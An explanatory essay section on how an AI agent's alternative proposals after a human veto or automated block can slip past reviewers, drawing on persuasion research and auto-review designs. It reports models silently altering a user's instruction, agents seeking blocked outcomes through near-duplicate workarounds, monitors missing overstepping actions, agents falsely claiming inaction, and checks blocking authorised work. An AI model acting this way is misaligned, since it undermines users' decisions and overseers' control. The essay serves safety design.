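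*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, offers two hypotheses about how supervision wears people down. Demanding supervision may lead developers to approve code they don't fully understand, and developers who watch an agent's output as it runs may read its approval requests less closely. If the second hypothesis is right, a reviewer who has followed the server agent's work all afternoon may be a worse judge of its next proposal than their attentiveness suggests.

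This evidence doesn't directly show how people judge alternatives, because Anthropic's testers had not just vetoed something. A veto might be a sign that the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose a fifth of reviewers read their prompts and catch 60% of the bad ones, while the rest click through and catch 2%. Together they catch 13.6%, the same as the testers. The reviewers who read their prompts would account for 88% of the vetoes, so people who had vetoed one bad proposal would catch about 53% of bad alternatives. If everyone's attention instead comes and goes at random, a veto doesn't predict the next decision, and people would still catch only 13.6% of bad alternatives. These groups are invented, but it would be easy to test which case is closer to the truth by repeating the experiment and showing a second dangerous command to everyone who refuses the first.

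Adding a second reviewer doesn't help much if both are inattentive. If each independently catches 13.6% of bad proposals, together they catch 25%. Adding an automated check helps more. In Anthropic's test, the check and the testers together caught 90% of the commands, though the testers caught only six that the check had missed. But the commands in that test were obviously dangerous. A check that isn't given the reason for the veto has no basis for blocking a proposal to move the backups tonight, even though the reviewer may have been trying to prevent exactly that.

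The second opinion could also be optional. In one experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people saw another opinion beside an AI's advice only if they clicked a "Request" button. People who don't want the second opinion then don't have to read it, but a reviewer who is approving proposals unread won't click the button. For tired reviewers, it is safer to rely on a safeguard that needs no attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo unwanted effects, so that they don't have to spot every problem beforehand.

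### Trust that the agent has taken the point

Even an attentive reviewer may approve an alternative because they assume it answers their objection. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how badly this can go. 360 American adults were each given an invented $10,000 investment in a startup. Each worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging other investors to join, and sent it. Then the lead investor withdrew most of the money. The participants all chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

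For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it as they had asked, and nothing marked the change. They could send the letter, request changes or hold it back, and 45 (75%) sent it. Only 7 of the 60 sent a letter that cancelled the investment, compared with 53 of 60 in a group whose assistant wrote what they had asked for.

Participants could read the whole letter, and those who asked for it to announce their exit got a corrected version. But when participants asked about tone or wording, the assistant tidied the letter and kept the substitution. The altered letter seemed like ordinary help, and people who received it were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people who received the right one.

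Some of the 45 may have been content with the letter they sent, since 34 of them said afterwards that they wanted suspension. In the comparison group, 43% also said this afterwards, which suggests that the decision to cancel was not very firm. The other 11, or 18% of their group, said they still wanted to cancel, but their letter had done something else. That 18% is a safer estimate of the harm than 75%. Yang measured intentions only after the letters had gone out, so it isn't clear whether the 34 noticed the change and agreed with it, or adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done.

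The participants had not vetoed a proposal by the assistant, but they had decided against keeping the investment. The letter did not end the investment, so in that respect it nearly duplicated what they had rejected. The assistant's replies in this experiment were scripted, but real models do something similar. In a separate test, Yang had six models help a founder think through a stock market listing, until the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the email announced a pause or a delay instead.

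On the server, the reviewer might veto the deletion and tell the agent to compress the folder instead. The agent could then write a script that compresses the folder and then deletes everything over two years old, and the reviewer might approve it because it includes the compression they asked for. Yang recommends that a system disclose any such departure outside the document itself, show the difference in a preview, and get explicit approval for it. This is sound advice, but it depends on the agent recognising that it has departed from the instruction, which is another reason for the software to list the affected files itself.

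Open disagreement had the opposite effect from substitution. When the assistant challenged or resisted the decision before producing a draft, only 47% to 60% of participants sent a letter, but every letter they sent carried out the cancellation. Just asking whether participants wanted to hear its view lowered the share who sent a letter to 61%, from 88% when it complied. An agent that raises its doubts before drafting therefore protects the reviewer's decision but makes the task less likely to get done.

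People may trust an agent too little, rather than too much, straight after a veto. The reviewer saw the first proposal as a mistake, and people tend to lose confidence in software after they see it err. They also become less willing to grant an agent access to their data. A reviewer may then reject a good alternative. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes distrust that lowered accuracy, though it had a different cause. Participants answered a question themselves and could then revise their answer if an AI disagreed. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A treatment aimed at their concern for their image made them follow its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. From these two figures, the study estimates that the answers they preferred to the AI's were right only about 25% of the time.

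This bears on a popular remedy, asking for the human's own idea before showing the agent's. After a veto, the server agent would withhold its alternative until the reviewer had filled in or skipped a text box. Such measures are called *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people think before they can rely on a machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whom Yang cites, found that these functions can reduce overreliance on AI advice.

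Asking for the reviewer's own idea works well when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. It is much less useful when they don't know what is on the disk, since their idea may be poor and they may defend it because it is theirs. It also does little for fatigue. A reviewer on their fiftieth prompt will skip the box, or type a full stop if the software requires an answer. The agent should probably ask only when the veto suggests a specific objection, such as when the reviewer has stopped to read the file list, and it should always let them skip the question.

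### A smaller request after a refusal

The two remaining causes come from research on the *door-in-the-face effect*, in which people are more willing to grant a smaller request after refusing a larger one from the same person.

*The Door in the Face Technique*, from the Program on Negotiation, describes a 1975 experiment in which Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed that people are more likely to accept a request after refusing a larger one. On an American university campus, assistants asked passers-by whether they would accompany a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo, unpaid, and about 17% agreed. They first asked other people to spend two hours a week as an unpaid counsellor at a detention centre for at least two years, and everyone refused. When the assistants then asked these people about the zoo trip, 50% agreed.

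In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated another of the 1975 experiments with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, using three groups, as in the original. The table shows how many agreed to go to the zoo.

| What people heard first | Original, 1975 | Cologne, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
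| A different request of about the same size as the zoo trip | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The difference between 51.3% and 37.9% would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. In the middle row, simply asking again didn't make people more likely to agree, so the second request has to be smaller than the refused one to increase compliance. An agent that responds to a refused deletion by proposing another of the same size should gain nothing from this effect, though it may still gain from the person's fatigue.

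The average effect is much weaker than the famous figures suggest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews the human studies, putting the correlation at roughly 0.07 to 0.15 and reporting an odds ratio of 1.46 from one synthesis. If 30% of people would grant a request on its own, that odds ratio raises the share to about 38%. In the 1975 zoo experiment, the odds rose fivefold.

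*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), the newest synthesis, distinguishes between agreeing to a request and carrying it out. The strategy's correlation with agreeing is 0.14 over 89 comparisons, which is about the difference between 43 and 57 people in a hundred agreeing. Its correlation with carrying out the request is 0.08 over 53 comparisons, or about the difference between 46 and 54 people in a hundred doing so. An earlier synthesis by the same lead researcher found no statistically reliable effect on behaviour. Donovan (2012), in *‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance*, reports his view that the technique gets people to promise a donation but not to give the money.

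That gap between promising and doing doesn't protect a reviewer. Someone who agrees to take children to the zoo can still stay home on Saturday, but when a reviewer clicks "Yes", the agent deletes the files. The larger of the two figures is therefore more relevant. The synthesis also found a stronger effect on agreement where fewer people would have granted the smaller request on its own. This would be a concern if it holds for agents, because a worse first proposal would most increase approval of the proposals that reviewers would otherwise veto.

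According to Jordan, the effect requires that the same requester make both requests, or at least that the first requester remain present, and that the second request follow without delay. The server agent meets both conditions, since it makes both proposals within seconds. The effect also requires a good cause, such as a charity, and freeing disk space hardly counts as one. If the first request is outrageous or illegitimate, people agree to the smaller one less often than if they had heard it alone. Deleting a year-old folder is not outrageous, but an agent that first proposed wiping the server would probably make the reviewer suspicious of everything it proposed afterward.

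### Contrast with the vetoed action

One explanation of the effect is that people judge the small request by comparing it with the large one. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, tested this against the rival idea that people repay a concession. Student callers phoned 77 other students and asked them to volunteer for two hours at a mental health agency. Some heard only that request. Others first refused the usual two-year commitment. Two further groups first refused a different two-hour job, so the second request was no shorter than the first. The caller told one of these groups that the second job would be easier for them, and told the other that it would benefit the caller less.

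| How the second request differed from the refused one | Agreed by telephone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Same length, but "easier for you" | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| Same length, but worse for the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| No earlier request | 28.6% | 14.3% |

People agreed much more often when the second request was easier for them, but a sacrifice by the caller made little or no difference. The groups had only about twenty people each, though, and "easier for you" is a selling point even with nothing to compare it to. When Cialdini and colleagues described the large and small requests together and let people choose, people agreed no more often than those who heard only the small one. This is evidence against the idea that a large request simply makes a small one look smaller. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may have to consider and refuse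 the large request by itself before it becomes their standard of comparison.

If so, an agent that shows several options together should cause less distortion than one that reveals them one by one. This is another reason to offer a short list before any veto.

Miller and colleagues also point out that, without the large request, people might compare the small request with doing nothing for the caller. For a reviewer, doing nothing is the right comparison, so the natural remedy is to show the no-action option as an equal choice, with a button of the same size and its own line of consequences. In the server example, it could read "Leave the disk as it is: about a month of space left". A bare "No" button sounds like a refusal of the agent, whereas this wording describes an outcome the reviewer might reasonably prefer.

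This should help against contrast in particular, though nobody appears to have tested it on approvals after a veto. It probably won't be enough alone, since the clinicians in the X-ray trial could always cancel and hardly ever did.

Another common suggestion is for the agent to state what has changed since the vetoed action. This is necessary, since otherwise the reviewer has to compare two commands from memory. But it can easily backfire, because the more clearly the agent describes the improvement, the more likely the reviewer is to judge the new action by comparison with the vetoed one. For example, "This keeps the latest backup and is much safer than my first proposal" is true, but it is nearly the same message as "easier for you", which had the highest rate of agreement in the telephone experiment.

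The description should therefore include what has stayed the same, and it should compare the alternative with no action as well. For deleting all the backups but the latest, the agent could write:

- Changed: keeps the latest backup.
- Not changed: permanently deletes every older one.
- Compared with leaving the disk alone: frees 380 gigabytes, and nobody can get the older versions back.

A reviewer who vetoed the first deletion because it was irreversible would see from the middle line that the second proposal is irreversible too. The agent may not know which unchanged feature matters, so it should prioritize any that could have led to the veto. A program, rather than the agent, should compare the two lists of files. A tired reviewer will read about three short lines at most.

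### A felt duty to return a concession

The other, social explanation is that people feel they ought to repay favours, so if someone retreats from a large request to a small one, the person who refused feels obliged to give way too. Cialdini himself proposed this, and Genschow and colleagues think their results support it. It explains why the effect occurs only when the same person makes both requests. In one of the 1975 experiments, about 32% of people agreed to the small request when it was the only one they heard, but only about 11% agreed when a different person had just made the large one. Contrast alone would have made the small request look just as small, whoever made it. Jordan lists guilt and a sense of social responsibility as other possible explanations, and notes that researchers still disagree after fifty years.

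People probably don't owe a program anything, since the server agent gives up nothing when it settles for a smaller deletion. Büttner and colleagues, who study human-machine interaction, cite mixed evidence on whether people reciprocate. In one experiment, people spent longer helping a computer if it had been useful to them before. In another, participants whom a robot had offered extra money for a small favour later helped it less than the others did.

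The closest thing to a direct test is *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023), in which a humanoid robot asked 102 passers-by in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, to help international students get to know German culture. It asked 49 people to help at a single two-hour event, and 51.0% agreed. It asked the other 53 to help for two hours a week over two years, and made the smaller request only to those who said no. In that group, 41.5% agreed to one request or the other. Making the larger request first therefore gave the robot no advantage, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

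Almost a quarter of those who heard the two-year request accepted it, far more than in the human experiments. Of the 40 who refused, only 9 (22.5%) then agreed to the single event. Büttner and colleagues rightly decline to read this as a reversal of the effect, because the most willing people had already said yes and so were not in the comparison. The robot followed a script, and people may have been unusually agreeable because they had come over to the stand to talk to it. The experiment is too small to exclude a modest effect of the size found between humans, but it does count against the idea that people feel a strong duty to compromise with a machine.

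Today's agents may evoke more of this feeling than the robot did, since they can apologise, sound disappointed and explain how much work they have done. People may also find it harder to refuse the same asker twice than once. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, a set of four studies, found that people seeking help were more likely than potential helpers to expect someone who had refused one request to refuse another of similar size. If the potential helpers predicted their own behaviour correctly, a person who has refused once is more open to a second request than the asker expects.

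The easiest precaution is to avoid wording the proposal as a concession. An agent should write "Another option is to delete the backups over two years old" rather than "All right, could I at least delete the older ones?", which presents the alternative as a compromise that deserves one in return. The agent should also not mention how long it spent looking for the alternative.

Waiting would also help, because the human effect needs both requests to come in one continuous exchange. If the disk won't fill up for a month, the agent can put its alternative in a note and let the reviewer decide tomorrow. The delay should weaken both the contrast and any sense of obligation, and the reviewer may be less tired. If the disk is nearly full, a second reviewer who never saw the first proposal can decide instead. That person has no vetoed action to compare the alternative with and no refusal to make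 up for.

But this person may also know nothing about the objection, and could approve a near-duplicate of the vetoed action in good faith. The agent should pass on the reason for the veto, if it has one, without describing the vetoed action. For example, it could say that somebody may still need the backups in a folder, which any reviewer can take into account. If it added that a colleague had refused to let it delete all 400 gigabytes, deleting 380 would look like a compromise. If the agent doesn't know the reason, it is better to go back to the person who vetoed the action.

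Reviewers who work with the same agent every day may also learn to recognise a pattern of large requests followed by smaller ones. Program on Negotiation describes an experiment in which 180 students played buyers and sellers in two successive negotiations. Sellers who recognised the technique in the first negotiation made tougher opening demands in the second and got better results. They also trusted the buyer less and more often chose to work with someone else afterwards. An agent could lose a reviewer's trust in the same way without intending the pattern, if it works down a list of deletions from largest to smallest. The reviewer may then start to veto good alternatives, or hold out for a better one each time.

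## How many alternatives to propose before stopping

An agent that can keep proposing alternatives may eventually get approval for one that the reviewer should have vetoed. Suppose every proposal the server agent makes is harmful, and the reviewer catches each one with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

1 − *c*^*k*

If *c* is 0.9, this probability is 10% for one proposal, 19% for two, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Few human reviewers are that reliable. The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action refused 60% of the excessive ones, which would make the probability 78% for three proposals. Some automated checks reach 90%. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI's check for Codex denied the action in 90.3% of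 invented cases where an agent overstepped its task.

The figures change if the proposals are not independent:

| Assumption | 1 proposal | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer always catches 90% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 65% |
| Catch rate falls by a tenth after each proposal | 10% | 27% | 47% | Over 99% |
| All the proposals share one fault | 10% | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The second row represents fatigue. In the third, the shared fault is obvious in four tasks out of five, where the reviewer always catches it, and subtle in the fifth, where the reviewer misses it half the time. The average catch rate is still 90%, but the risk can't exceed 20% however many proposals the agent makes, because the reviewer catches the fault in every proposal for the tasks where it is obvious.

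Further proposals are also less useful when they resemble earlier ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a language model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, proposing ten near-duplicates gives the server agent little more chance of finding an acceptable action than proposing just one of them.

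### Why later approvals are worse

Usually some of the proposals are good. Suppose 30% are, and the reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the harmful ones. The first proposal then leads to a good approval 27% of the time, a harmful approval 7% of the time and a veto 66% of the time. Let *a* be the chance of a good approval, *b* the chance of a harmful one, and *s* their sum. Iyengar shows that the chance of a good approval within *k* proposals is

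(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

With three proposals, the system has a 57% chance of getting a correct action accepted, and more proposals never raise that chance above 79%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the corresponding results for a system that retries until a proposal passes. If each proposal has probability *s* of passing and probability *b* of passing despite being wrong, the accepted action is wrong with probability *b*/*s*, here 21%, and the system needs 1/*s* attempts on average, here about three.

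If these rates never change, limiting the number of proposals doesn't make an approved action less likely to be harmful, because each further proposal adds good and harmful approvals in the same proportion. A better check does reduce that risk. If two independent reviewers both had to approve, only 3% of approved actions would be harmful, though getting an approval would take four proposals on average.

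But the rates do change, because each veto makes it more likely that the task has no good alternative. Suppose 60% of proposals are good in half of all tasks and none are good in the other half, so the overall average is still 30%. The percentages below are shares of all tasks.

| Proposal | Good action approved | Harmful action approved | Good approvals per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 7% | 3.9 |
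| Second | 11% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Third | 5% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

If the harm from a bad approval equals the benefit from a good one, the agent should make up to three proposals. If the harm is twice the benefit, the limit is two, and at three times it is one. At four times, the agent should propose nothing. The limit falls in this way even if taking up the reviewer's time has no downside and their attention never fades.

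Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programming tasks. Language models wrote up to 200 solutions per task, and the first to pass a basic set of tests counted as the answer. The researchers then checked that answer with stricter tests. A correct answer earned 1 point, a faulty one lost between 0 and 8 points, and no answer scored 0. When the penalty for a faulty answer was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The share of faulty answers rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early. For some models this share rose slowly, and the best limit was much higher.

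Those tests couldn't get tired and didn't reject correct solutions, and the models learned nothing from a rejection. A human reviewer can get tired, which is a reason to allow fewer alternatives on the server. It may make sense to allow more if the agent works out why the reviewer vetoed its first proposal, because its second should then be better.

### The optimiser's curse

The option that looks best is often one the agent has overestimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which every option is worth exactly 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by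 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten.

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The gap between estimate and true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. That gap averages zero for the best option, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

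If an AI system searches more widely after a veto, it may find a better alternative, but it will also tend to overrate the one it picks. This bias is weaker when the options differ more in true value, and that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their original figures.

It is also weaker when the estimates share the same error, as when the agent misjudges how much space everything takes up. Suppose two options are worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With independent errors, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates share one error, it is too high only half the time, and the errors cancel out on average. But the agent can also do nothing, and it probably knows the value of that option more accurately. If it knows that doing nothing is worth 0, it will act only when both estimates are too high, so every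 action it takes will turn out worse than estimated.

The reviewer selects from the proposals after the AI system has made its own selection. A reviewer who is trying to choose well approves a harmful proposal only if they overrate it too, so approval after several vetoes may mean only that this proposal's faults were harder to see than those of the vetoed ones.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of what such options are usually worth. If similar clean-ups have brought no benefit on average, and half the variation in the agent's estimates is error, the agent should lower an estimate of 3 to 1.5. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. The server agent could compare the space past clean-ups were expected to free with the space they actually freed, but it would have much less data on how often clean-ups harmed someone.

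### What stopping early costs

Some vetoes are mistaken, and sometimes a good alternative remains. In the invented tasks above, stopping after one proposal instead of three would prevent a harmful approval in 10% of tasks but also a good one in 16%.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, describes three episodes in which software blocked something the user had clearly authorised. In one, a user had given Codex full access and turned off approval requests. The software still rejected deletions of cache folders and single files that the user had checked and authorised. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", which didn't identify the rule, and the user had no way to approve the deletions.

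Often there is another way to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The agents that Sankar and colleagues tested recovered from at most 9% of denials, but that figure excludes agents that found a different solution. OpenAI's figure includes them, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged the solutions acceptable.

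### Claude Code's "deny-and-continue"

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the reviewer with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rule called *deny-and-continue*, which determines what happens after the check blocks an action:

1. The agent receives the reason for the block.
2. The software instructs it to respect the boundary in good faith, which means finding a safer path and not a way around the block.
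3. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the human.

Knowing the reason for a veto should help the agent avoid the same fault and waste fewer attempts. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, explaining denials cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude usually receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", which doesn't tell it what would be acceptable.

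The good-faith instruction is meant to prevent near-duplicates, which a counter can't distinguish from real alternatives. It works only if the agent cooperates, so the rule also needs a limit that the software enforces.

Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be chance. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. Either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the check keeps making the same mistake, and a person can tell which. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the check lacks information about the user's systems.

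The limit of twenty blocks applies even when an agent's dangerous attempts are scattered among harmless actions. It also leaves room for occasional errors, since mistaken blocks alone would reach it only after about 5,000 harmless actions. Until then, the agent only has to retry once after each mistaken block.

However, the limits can't make up for a weak check. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful action getting through is 43% in three harmful attempts and 98% in twenty, if the misses are independent. They probably aren't. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, and it might well repeat that mistake for similar actions.

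Anthropic's engineering article says that the program shuts down if it reaches a limit and has no human to ask. The current documentation says instead that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, so the limit no longer restricts how many alternatives the agent can try when no human is present.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for Codex. After a denial, the agent must find a safer path and may not pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The software interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues say the interruption is partly meant to make it harder for the agent to game the check. If one request in every 30 were dangerous and the check denied it each time, the agent would never reach OpenAI's limits but would reach Anthropic's limit of twenty denials after 600 requests. But a very long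 and mostly harmless session can reach Anthropic's limit through mistaken blocks alone.

### When the veto comes from a person

If a human reviewer vetoes three actions, the agent should treat that as their answer and take no action unless they ask for something else. When an automated check blocks three actions, the agent can return control to the user, who can overrule the check, but after a human veto there is no higher authority to turn to.

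Each proposal also demands more of a human reviewer than of an automated check. The human has to spend time on it, can tire, and usually reads the agent's arguments for it. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the automated check's input so that the agent can't use them to win approval.

A person who vetoes one action may also have meant to rule out others. Salerno and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps pressing for something the user thinks they have refused can severely damage trust. In auto mode, the check enforces any boundary the user states, such as "don't push", until the user lifts it, even if Claude judges that the user's condition has been met. But the check finds these boundaries by rereading the conversation, so it can miss one after the software shortens a long conversation. If the reviewer says "leave the backups alone", a permanent rule that blocks their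 deletion is safer than relying on the conversation.

Three vetoes in a row is therefore too high a limit when the reviewer is human. A sensible default is for the server agent to make one more proposal after the first veto, either a single alternative or a short list. If the reviewer rejects that too, the agent should stop unless the reviewer asks for more. A reviewer who asks for another idea is probably paying attention and so is less likely to approve it carelessly.

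### Other stopping rules

A fixed limit is easy to understand, and software can enforce it without relying on the agent's judgement. But the limit is the same for temporary files as for the only copy of a database.

A stricter limit for higher stakes avoids this. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes an extreme version in which the agent is not allowed to revise its own plan if the action is forbidden outright, can't be undone or might not be permissible. Instead, it must stop and tell a human its intended action, the rule involved and its reasoning. This suits deleting backups. But after an unexplained veto, the agent can rarely be sure what is permissible, so the third condition, taken literally, would make it ask almost every time.

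The agent could also stop when another proposal is no longer worth the reviewer's time. If *G* is the benefit of a good action, *L* the loss from a harmful one and *r* the cost of one review, it should propose again only if

*aG* − *bL* > *r*

where *a* and *b* are the chances that the next proposal leads to a good or a harmful approval. For a third proposal in the invented tasks, these chances are about 9.7% and 8.9%. If *G* and *L* are both 1, the proposal is worth less than 0.01, so almost any review cost is a reason to stop after two.

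This rule uses all the relevant information, but the agent supplies the numbers, and the optimiser's curse inflates its estimate of the benefit. It is safer to combine the rule with a fixed limit, so that the agent's calculation can make it stop before the limit but never continue past it.

Finally, the agent can list what it has found and let the human choose. This works well if the human knows something the agent doesn't and has time to use it. *AC4A* also includes the opposite approach, a setting in which the agent retries the denied action until the software automatically grants the missing permission. That may be useful in an experiment, but it means a denial doesn't stop the action.

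### Whether agents know when to stop

Agents are noticeably worse at holding back than at acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

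The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions of the task correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Newer models have since replaced these, but Liu and colleagues found that a model's ability to complete tasks only weakly predicted its ability to abstain, so general progress may not be enough to improve abstention.

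Agents often carried on despite seeing the problem. When the problem emerged only during the work, they had already seen the evidence in 74% of failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

None of these tasks includes a veto. Agents may do better after one, because it is a much clearer signal than a contradiction buried in a file. But a veto doesn't show whether an acceptable alternative exists, and in the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, about one denial in five had no fix. Agents don't reliably recognise such cases, so the software should count the proposals and enforce the limit.

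An agent that stops should also say so clearly. Liu and colleagues' agents took no forbidden action but didn't tell the user they were abstaining in 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed that they hadn't. The server agent should report that it has changed nothing, how long the remaining space will last and what it needs to know to continue. The software should check the claim that nothing has changed against its own record of the commands that ran.
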